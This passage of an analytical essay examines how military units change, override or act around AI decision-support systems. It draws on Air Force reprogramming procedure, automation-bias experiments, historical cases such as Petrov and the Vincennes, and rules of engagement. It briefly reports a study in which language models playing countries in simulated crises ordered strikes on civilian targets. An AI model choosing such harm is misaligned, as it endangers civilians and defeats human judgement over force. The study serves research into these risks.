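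The US Air Force has a detailed procedure, called reprogramming, for keeping the files up to date. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a unit that notices a new signal or a fault sends a request to its major command, one of the large headquarters below the Air Force's own. The command validates the request and passes it to a reprogramming centre, which builds the change and tests it in a laboratory. The command then sends a message authorising the unit to install it. The message is "authorization, not direction", so the unit's commander makes the final choice of what to load. The unit reports back within 72 hours of installation. In combat the centre works around the clock and aims to release an emergency change within 24 hours of validation.

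Under the manual, before a routine or urgent change goes out, the centre checks that the new data work with the equipment that ground crews use to load and test them. To save time, the Air Force sends out emergency data before that check. A ground crew may then see a fault that does not exist, and the centre has to send a message telling them to ignore it. A change to mission data alone does not count as a modification of the aircraft, so nobody has to fill in a modification proposal. A change can therefore alter what an aircraft recognises as a threat without appearing in the records that track modifications.

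Reprogramming is authorised, and it is a precedent from older technology. It lets the commander at the base choose, but only between files that specialists have built.

### Instructions, agents and the tools units build

Anyone who can type can write instructions for a language model, so this layer is easier to change than its place in the table suggests. The effects are also harder to see. Suppose a staff officer tells a summarising tool to leave out reports more than two days old. The model and its settings stay the same, but the briefings become shorter and clearer, and they omit last week's report that a former barracks is now a clinic. An officer at the next desk, using the same tool without that instruction, still sees the report.

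An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a database, comparing the results and passing them to another program. An instruction to an agent therefore changes what it does as well as what it writes. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on an agent meant for targeting and notes continuing concern about how to govern such agents. In *C-2 Essay*, a manager at a defence supplier suggested to Osborn that one approach is to treat the AI like a human user who needs credentials, since it might move data unintentionally.

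Senior US officers encourage their staffs to experiment. Osborn reports that commanders' updates in US Army Pacific begin with a "data minute" to discuss uses for generative AI and agents. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the number of AI users grew by about 1,420,000, or 1,775%, in a year, which implies a rise from about 80,000 to 1.5 million. This use is authorised in general, but permission to use a tool does not settle whether a user may connect it to targeting data or rely on an agent that a colleague built last week. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not settle this either, because it excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

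Kreps describes a less official practice, "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source AI tools without formal acquisition, for example to draft intelligence summaries with a language model. She gives few details, and her most concrete example, a US soldier who paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone during a Pacific exercise, may not have involved AI. The soldier had no directive or training for the tactic, and it worked in an exercise without serious jamming. It is unclear whether shadow adoption is authorised. Some of it may break security rules, and some may not be covered by any rule.

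Messaging apps offer a precedent for how such a gap can close. Ukrainian soldiers took up Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate because the apps were convenient. The habit was well established by September 2024, when the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices and warned that Russia could use it to track movements or adjust missile strikes. Kreps recommends giving units secure tools for the same jobs, so that they have less reason to find their own.

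### New models and new code

Retraining adjusts the numbers inside a model by running it on new examples. It can reduce both missed targets and false alarms, which no change of threshold can do, but it can also increase both. The change affects every input, including situations nobody thought to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This is a fair description of the model, but it fits thresholds and modes less well, because a unit can undo the designers' cautious choices in seconds.

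Retraining is also the layer where a questionable decision is hardest to detect afterwards. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. The people labelled as Hamas operatives included civil-defence workers. The source thought this made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians whose communications resembled theirs. An intelligence officer who saw only a high score could not have known that it came from a loose definition months earlier. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants also applies to this claim.

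New code can change any of the other layers, and in Ukraine it has reached the front quickly. Delta, a system backed by Ukraine's defence ministry, combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. According to Kreps, developers updated the live system while units were fighting with it, adding features such as automated target recognition. Updates arrived in days instead of months. This is a documented AI case, but the updates were authorised. Kreps describes developers making them in a programme the ministry sanctioned, not battalion commanders rewriting the software themselves.

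Militaries can also deploy a system before they finish writing the rules for it. Kreps notes that India deployed Akashteer, an AI-supported air-defence network, in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures. An officer who adjusts a system in that period may find that no rule covers the change.

### Changing it here or waiting for the centre

One argument for local change is that the enemy keeps changing. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the US Air Force wing that reprograms electronic-warfare equipment, described the contest as one of "perpetual novelty" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. During the Cold War, units had to send a new signal to a laboratory and wait for a fix, which could take weeks or months, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform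 development* (2025). A unit at the front may notice a new signal within minutes. It also knows whether it is facing a massed raid or an empty sky, which made the difference between 83% and 31% precision in the invented example.

But the centre has become much faster. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that, after an exercise, Koslov's wing could update more than 30 Air Force systems within three hours, where it had previously done so every quarter. Koslov told Air Combat Command that beating China would require updates in less than three hours. According to C4ISRNET, he also saw no need to scatter specialists around a theatre of war and preferred to concentrate them. If a central team can respond within hours, much of the argument for letting units alter their own data no longer applies. It still applies when a drone is five minutes away, but then a unit can usefully change only the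 settings already on its screen, mainly the mode and the threshold.

One argument against local changes is that they can leave a system in an untested configuration. Six settings with two positions each give 64 configurations, and a laboratory that has tested only the standard one knows little about how the others behave. Another is that a change can remain in place after the need for it has passed. Suppose an officer loosens the threshold during a raid and forgets to restore it. That night only 10 of 10,000 objects are real targets. The system flags 9 of them and about 200 other objects, so about 4% of its flags are correct, and the next watch may not know why the screen is full of hostile tracks.

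Different versions also make it harder for units to fight together. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed but have different default settings. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, and the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. They cover the same ground twice and lose part of the window for the strike. Koslov raised the related problem that, in a contested environment, the wing must be able to track which units have received new data.

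A local mistake stays small only if other units don't receive its results. Suppose the air-defence officer lowers the threshold to 70, the system labels a friendly drone hostile, and the label goes to a neighbouring unit without the score. The neighbour's threshold is still 90 and its system has raised no alarm, but its crew now sees a hostile track that another unit appears to have confirmed. If engineers later save the track as a training example, the mistake enters the next model. Central changes carry the same risk on a larger scale, since a faulty file can reach every aircraft that uses it.

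The Air Force has tried to combine speed with some knowledge of the consequences. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a faster wartime process in which specialists use a risk matrix to tell commanders how much risk a hurriedly prepared file carries. The commander can then decide whether an imperfect file is better than an old one. The air-defence officer's equivalent would be a card beside the console showing how many false alarms to expect at 70 and at 90, both in a raid and on a quiet night.

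## Ignoring or overriding an AI recommendation

An officer who distrusts an AI system can override its recommendation without changing the system. The air-defence officer can leave the threshold at 90, see the software label a track hostile, and hold fire anyway. The override doesn't show in the settings, so higher command may never learn of it.

An officer who is supposed to decide whether to fire must be free to reject an AI recommendation. If the officer had to fire at whatever the software labelled hostile, the software would in effect choose the targets. The officer would exercise no judgment, although US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

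The AI's recommendation can also be bad. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which three language models played the countries involved. All three chose civilian targets, with Llama 3.1 ordering an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordering 0.90. Newer models have since replaced these three, which had not been adapted for military use, so the figures don't carry over to systems in the field. But the nearly fourfold gap suggests that how much an officer should doubt a recommendation depends on the model, and the officer may not know which model produced it.

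### Rejecting advice, disobeying an order, skipping a check

Suppose the brigade leaves the decision to fire with the air-defence officer. The software labels a track hostile, but the officer takes it for a friendly drone on its way home and holds fire. Even if the drone turns out to be hostile and hits a fuel depot, the officer has acted within their authority and broken no rule, though superiors may think the decision showed poor judgement.

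If the brigade has ordered its units never to fire on a track that the software labels friendly, an officer who fires on one has disobeyed, even if he or she is sure the label is wrong. Johnson's claim requires this situation, but no documented case with current AI is known.

An order might instead require the officer to check every hostile label against a second sensor before firing. An officer who fires on the label alone during a raid has followed the AI's recommendation but still acted without authority. Johnson doesn't list this case, though time pressure makes it at least as likely as rejecting a recommendation, because accepting a label is much faster than checking it.

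Reports of 20-second target reviews in Gaza would fit this description if orders required a fuller check. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets was probably wrong. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. On that account, the operators were following the rules, and any fault lay in the rules.

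A commander also can't override a choice that never reaches the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes AI workflows that select the options before a commander weighs them. The commander can reject a building the software highlights but can't consider one it left out. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. Neither paper supports its argument with measurements.

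### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured how future officers respond to an AI system's advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

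The participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, but in some of the harder ones the picture completely hid one of the three features.

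After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions, plus a control in which participants received no advice.

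| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right (share of the same rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the cadets were much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

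The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Cadets switched less often overall than the public, but the exact rates are less certain because the paper's tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%.

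Kahn and colleagues treat the third row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but this conclusion looks doubtful. They say they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. Since the cadets were usually right, such rounds could make up most of the 44%. The automation-bias figure doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answer to a wrong one.

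The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The study also could not test whether people fail to act when a system stays silent, and cadets answering a survey may behave differently from officers in combat. The largest gap for Johnson's conjecture is the effect of time pressure. Every test round had a deadline, but the paper doesn't report how results differed between 7 and 10 seconds, so it doesn't show whether pressure makes people defer more or less.

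The 2022 data came from a larger project, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the excess trust levelled off among those who knew more. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, so their result fits this pattern, although background in AI did not itself predict mistakes in the West Point analysis.

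### Soldiers, officers and planning staffs

In two experiments, serving Israeli military personnel were more suspicious of AI than of people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the experiments, which used a purpose-built replica of a real targeting system. There were 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They approved fewer strikes when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information closed the gap. The experiments showed no automation bias.

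The number of strikes officers approve does not show how good their decisions are. Rejecting a strike is a mistake only if the target was lawful and worth the harm, and an explanation that leads officers to approve more of a machine's targets is an improvement only if those targets are right.

In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to shoot or hold fire with a simulated remote weapon. Their orders required positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had none. In one set of clips, the trainees made more mistakes when the man on screen held a camera than when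 he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help.

The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. An officer looking at a dot on a radar screen has much less information. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Some survey evidence covers more senior officers, but it concerns only their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reported an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems whose features varied. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. The questions were about AI in strategic deliberations, which are very different from a company commander's problems. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members doubted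 the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

People who say they are wary of AI may still defer to it when it gives them a plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which a team of staff officers asked for a plan from Donovan, an AI tool running the 2024 model GPT-4o. The plan looked plausible but ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

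In a crisis exercise earlier that month, students using Donovan wrote a policy far less aggressive than the one it first recommended. But neither they nor the tool mentioned Taiwan, an oversight in a crisis with China. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from planners who had at least half an hour to think.

None of this military research isolates the effect of time pressure. The Australian experiment did not vary it, the wargames were not controlled tests of it, and the reported comparisons in the Israeli study concern the source of the information, the collateral damage and the amount of explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment that did vary time pressure, found that it did not make participants in a pathology task fall for wrong AI advice more often. They did move further towards the AI's answer, and their performance fell by more than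 the time limit alone would explain. This result is hard to transfer to an officer's decision to fire, which cannot shift partway towards the AI's answer as a pathologist's estimate can. To the extent that it does transfer, it fits the research Johnson cites on deference under pressure better than his suggestion that hurried officers may ignore their machines.

### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot crews

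The best-known overrides, and failures to override, come from older automation. According to Chatham House, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States on 26 September 1983 and then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the duty commander, had to verify the warning and report his assessment to his superiors. They reported to the general staff, which would consult the Soviet leader about retaliation. Johnson writes that Petrov overrode "a nuclear launch directive" from an automated warning system, but the system issued only a warning, and the decision to launch was not Petrov's.

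Chatham House puts the time available for checks at 8 to 15 minutes. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. No radar had confirmed the launches, he knew the satellite system had flaws, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

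Assessing the warning was Petrov's duty, so he was largely acting within his authority when he overrode it. Chatham House thinks that, despite standard procedure, he reported his own judgement that the alarm was false, and an alert may already have gone to the general staff automatically. In *TIME*'s account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he also told his superiors that the alarm was false, but a press summary at the National Security Archive suggests that he never notified them.

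On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker version of this account. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. Aegis supplied the data, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, so they had no system identification to override. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

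In 2003, Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as missiles. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no reply to its electronic request for identification. The crew had about one minute to decide. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down the US Navy F-18 that Johnson mentions, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The time those operators had to decide is less well established.

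In 2005 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Crews who accepted a false label were therefore doing roughly what the army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the mistake.

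These cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often people wrongly reject or wrongly accept a system's output. But they are evidence against a simple link between time pressure and rejecting that output. The Vincennes crew had less than four minutes and misread correct data, while a Patriot crew accepted a false classification when it had one minute.

### Whether an override should need permission

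Higher command could require officers to ask permission before they reject a recommendation. Someone outside the fight might catch a rejection that comes from fear or a misheard report, and the brigade would learn at once that a crew had lost confidence in its software. But the rule would delay only the officers who doubted a recommendation, since those who accepted it could still act immediately.

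In an invented example, officers doubt 100 recommendations to fire, and the software is wrong in 40 of them. If officers can reject the advice freely, they hold fire each time, sparing 40 wrong targets but letting 60 real threats through. If they need permission to reject it, and the chance of an answer in time is 39%, as in the first row of the earlier queue model, 61 cases get no answer. If officers must follow the software in those cases, they attack about 24 wrong targets and let no real threats through, assuming the brigade is right in every case it reaches. Requiring permission is therefore worse than free rejection if hitting a wrong target is more than about two and a half times as bad as missing a real one.

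The balance depends on how often the officers' doubts are right. If only 10 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, letting officers reject them freely would let 90 threats through, while the rule would lead to about six wrong attacks. Hitting a wrong target would then have to be about 15 times as bad as missing a threat for the rule to do more harm. The West Point and Israeli experiments don't show how often experienced officers are right when they disagree with a fielded system.

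The rule would also shift judgement from the person watching the track to someone who may not have seen it. It would punish officers even when they were right. An officer who saved a friendly drone by holding fire without an answer would have broken the rule, and might not hold fire the next time.

The effect of requiring permission to override a recommendation depends on what the officer wants to do instead. If the software recommends firing and the officer wants to hold back, the officer must fire if the brigade doesn't answer. If the software labels a track friendly and the officer wants to fire, the weapon stays unused until the brigade approves. The rule is much easier to defend in the second case, although there it is really a limit on unauthorised force. Holding fire can also be dangerous, such as when the track is a missile seconds from a ship.

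A middle course is to let officers override the AI freely but require them to record why. There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful with machines. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. However, the students were not in combat, and justifying a decision to an experimenter involves less pressure than justifying it to a superior officer.

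It matters when an officer has to make the record. Investigators pressed Petrov hard for failing to write down the details immediately, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, and he was reprimanded for errors in the logbook. Petrov said that he had been holding a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. A sensible recording duty would have the system save the track and the time automatically, and let the officer add a sentence once the danger had passed.

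The record should also cover some of the recommendations that officers accept. If only rejections require an explanation, a tired officer can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the machine. A record made afterwards won't stop a rash override, and an officer can invent a better reason than the real one, but it can reveal faults that no single crew could prove. If several watches reject hostile labels over the same stretch of coast, engineers know where to look, and the brigade can order a second check on tracks from there until the engineers find the cause.

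## Using force or other countermeasures without permission

Of the acts Johnson lists, a countermeasure is the most likely to widen a war because it acts directly on the enemy. A changed threshold or a rejected recommendation affects only the officer's own unit until somebody fires. Johnson fears that, in a crisis, a mismatch between what units do and what leaders want could cause inadvertent escalation, a widening of the war that no leader chose. No case involving AI has been documented, so the evidence has to come from older events, current rules and wargames.

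### From a jammed radio to a strike

In an invented example, a government wants to keep the fighting on its own side of a border. One of its army companies loses the video from its drones. Software classifies the interference as jamming, though a broken antenna or a friendly jammer could look much the same. A direction finder then traces the signal to a hill across the border. The commander could change frequency, move the company, jam the enemy in return or shell the hill. The brigade would have to approve the shelling, but the interference has also cut the radio link to the brigade. The commander shells the hill without approval, and the video comes back.

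The attack that makes the commander need permission also cuts off the radio contact needed to get it. In the earlier model of waiting, this reduces the chance of a timely answer from 39% to zero and raises the commander's expected loss from waiting from 6.1 to 10. The expected penalty for acting alone stays at 4.

Errors in detecting and locating a jammer compound. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time when it reports jamming, and the direction finder picks the right hill in 80% of those cases. The commander then has a 72% chance of shelling a real jammer, so more than one strike in four hits the wrong place or responds to an attack that never happened. If the screen shows only a red icon on a hill, the commander can't see either uncertainty.

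The enemy then has to judge whether the other government ordered the strike. Suppose the enemy's leaders had put the chance that this government had decided on a wider war at 10%. They think it would shell the hill 80% of the time if it had decided on one. If it hadn't, they expect a strike only 5% of the time, from an officer acting alone. After the strike, Bayes' rule raises their estimate of the chance that it had decided on a wider war to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If they thought the army so disciplined that officers acted alone only 1% of the time, the estimate would rise to 90%. An unauthorised strike is therefore more alarming when it comes from an army that rarely makes them, because the enemy is more likely to mistake it for a government decision.

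### When a reply succeeds locally and fails strategically

The shelling restored the video but broke the limit that the government wanted to keep. It may also have killed the jammer's crew, in response to jamming that had killed nobody. States have no agreed scale for comparing acts in different domains, so the enemy may see a large escalation in a reply that the commander considers equal.

A cyber operation against the jammer's control network would be quieter, but it might reveal a way into the network that an intelligence agency was saving for a more important moment. If the network also carries warnings of missile attack, the enemy could mistake the intrusion for the start of a much larger attack. The effects can also spread beyond the target. Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, as its forces invaded Ukraine, also cut the remote monitoring of about 5,800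 wind turbines in Germany. That was a state operation, and a company commander would rarely have such a tool.

Tactical units are more likely to have jammers, which can also cause harm far from the fighting. Vincent (2026) noted in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that jamming a drone can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners.

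### What self-defence already permits

Much of what looks like unauthorised force is authorised in advance as self-defence. The 2005 US standing rules of engagement, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in partly redacted form, give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means the threat of imminent force, and *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains that "imminent" need not mean immediate. Commanders at any level may make that judgement.

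Superiors can restrict the weapons and tactics a commander uses to accomplish a mission. According to the handbook, such restrictions never limit the right of unit self-defence. Political leaders who want a quiet border therefore can't simply order a US company to let itself be attacked. A commander who returns fire without asking permission may upset those leaders' plans and still be following the rules.

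The right has limits, although some are vague:

- **Purpose.** The commander may use force while the hostile act or intent continues. The rules allow pursuit on the same condition, so a revenge attack the next morning falls outside them.
- **Amount.** The response may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what is required to respond decisively.
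- **Warning.** The commander should give the other side a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit.
- **People protected.** Unit self-defence covers other US forces nearby. Only the president or the defence secretary may extend protection to foreign forces.

Under these rules, the company could shoot down a drone that was diving at it. Shelling the hill is harder to judge, because the definition of a hostile act includes force used directly to impede a unit's mission but doesn't mention jamming. If the jamming was guiding in an attack, the commander would have a good argument for hitting the jammer. If the jamming was only a nuisance, shelling the hill would look more like an ordinary mission, for which superiors can set limits.

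According to the handbook, the line between self-defence and a mission is not always clear. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, which discusses the standing rules, US Army colonel Corn argued that years of counter-insurgency had led soldiers to confuse self-defence with offensive targeting. Commanders can also stretch the right of self-defence deliberately, as General John Lavelle's superiors accused him of doing over air strikes on North Vietnam in 1971 and 1972.

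The rules also list doubts that an officer should consider before firing at something in the air. The object may be hard to identify, it may be a civilian aircraft, or its crew may be lost, in distress or trying to defect. AI could help with identification, but a "hostile" label produced in two seconds does not resolve the other doubts.

### Drones over American bases

In US drone defence, people can easily confuse having a weapon with having permission to use it. US Northern Command counted about 420 drone incursions over military installations in the year to September 2025, up from 230 the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026). New equipment doesn't by itself authorise a base commander to shoot (TWZ, *New Pentagon task force aims to accelerate drone defense*, 2025). A federal statute, section 130i, gives the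 Pentagon powers to protect certain sites. Every US installation also keeps its right of self-defence, whatever its status under the statute, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026).

Four recent documents dealt with different parts of the problem, and only the earliest widened permission to engage.

| Document | What it changed | Wider permission to engage? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of 8 December 2025 | Where commanders may act and what counts as a threat | Yes |
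| Memorandum of 28 September 2026 | Speed of technical, safety and legal approvals | No |
| Corrected copy of 5 November 2026 | Who handles the legal reviews | No |
| Agreement between five departments, announced 9 November 2026 | Joint testing and safety review of equipment | None announced |

The December guidance on defence against drones (C-UAS) replaced about ten older memoranda. It let commanders act beyond a base's fence line and classed unauthorised surveillance as a threat, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). The department deliberately avoided detailed engagement criteria to give commanders more flexibility. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that commanders were still expected to coordinate any action outside the fence.

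The September memorandum addressed the wait for permission to field equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it made officials treat their own delays as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) sets out the deadlines. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and software approvals should take days or weeks instead of months. If an approving office does nothing for 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office. Officials must also explain in writing any refusal to let a unit "employ" a system. The memorandum left the rules on operational use unchanged, although "employ" could be read as "fire".

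The services also no longer have to repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This makes it important to know when a setting has changed, because a unit that loosens the threshold on an approved system may no longer be using the configuration that the reviewers judged safe.

The November correction was narrower still and did not give base commanders more authority to shoot. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that it removed references to a deputy general counsel, dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy, and sent completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

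These documents concern domestic bases, where the main danger is to airliners and bystanders. A company in combat works under different rules. But the memorandum shows that leaders can cut months from one kind of approval without reducing the minutes between seeing a drone and getting permission to fire.

### The U-2 over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, in *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), and Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), reconstructed the decision from Soviet records and participants' accounts. General Stepan Grechko, who was responsible for air defence, could not reach the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev. The plane had photographed Soviet positions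 and would soon leave Cuban airspace. Grechko and General Leonid Garbuz, another of Pliyev's deputies, decided to fire.

The missile brought down the U-2, and the photographs never reached Washington. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was by then looking for a way out of the crisis, and the shot made an American attack more likely. President Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing any missile site that shot down a U-2. Some of them now thought the Kremlin had deliberately escalated, but Kennedy did not order a strike. Khrushchev misread the event too, and wrote to Fidel Castro as if the Cubans had shot the plane down.

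It remains unclear what the officers thought they were allowed to do. Pliyev had told Moscow the day before that he would use his air defences if American aircraft attacked, and Moscow had agreed. The U-2 carried no weapons, so on a plain reading it was not attacking. But the officers expected an invasion within hours, and Castro had ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American planes that morning. They may have believed that the war had practically begun.

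This precedent involves older technology, and the officers who gave the order were generals, well above company or battalion level. It is still close to what Johnson fears, because time pressure and an absent superior led to an act that worked locally but endangered the political aim. They fired because of surveillance, which the Pentagon's 2025 guidance counts as a threat when a drone conducts it over a protected American site. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft in one's own airspace is much less dangerous, but the argument about how the pictures might later be used is similar.

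### The dispute aboard B-59

The same day, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the heat aboard the Soviet submarines was extreme and equipment was breaking down. US forces dropped small practice charges as a signal to surface. The Navy had circulated its surfacing procedures three days earlier, but the Archive notes that the signals may have sounded very different to the sailors below.

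Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm Savitsky. Peace News, a campaign newspaper, compared this with the accounts of two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov. In all three accounts, Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced.

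Arkhipov put the danger at a different moment. In a 1997 talk reported by the History News Network, he said that after B-59 surfaced, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 cannon rounds. Searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov said that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and was not aboard B-59, told the archive's Svetlana Savranskaya that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the torpedo, and that Arkhipov called him back after realising that the Americans were signalling.

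Historians still disagree about when Savitsky came closest to firing, how serious he was and how much Arkhipov did to stop him. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov avoided discussing the nuclear weapon and his own role. Peace News writes that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. However, the Soviet captains later gave different accounts of their orders, including whether they could use the torpedo without word from Moscow.

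If B-59's orders required Moscow's permission to fire the nuclear torpedo, Arkhipov helped prevent an unauthorised nuclear attack. If they let a captain fire it when under attack, Savitsky could have started a nuclear war without disobeying them, because he wrongly believed he was being attacked.

### Wargames with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where autonomous weapons are widespread. Players acted for the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. Some signalled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

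The study is now mainly of historical interest. It was based on one exploratory game in which people imagined how future machines would behave, so it can show how such an escalation might happen but not how often.

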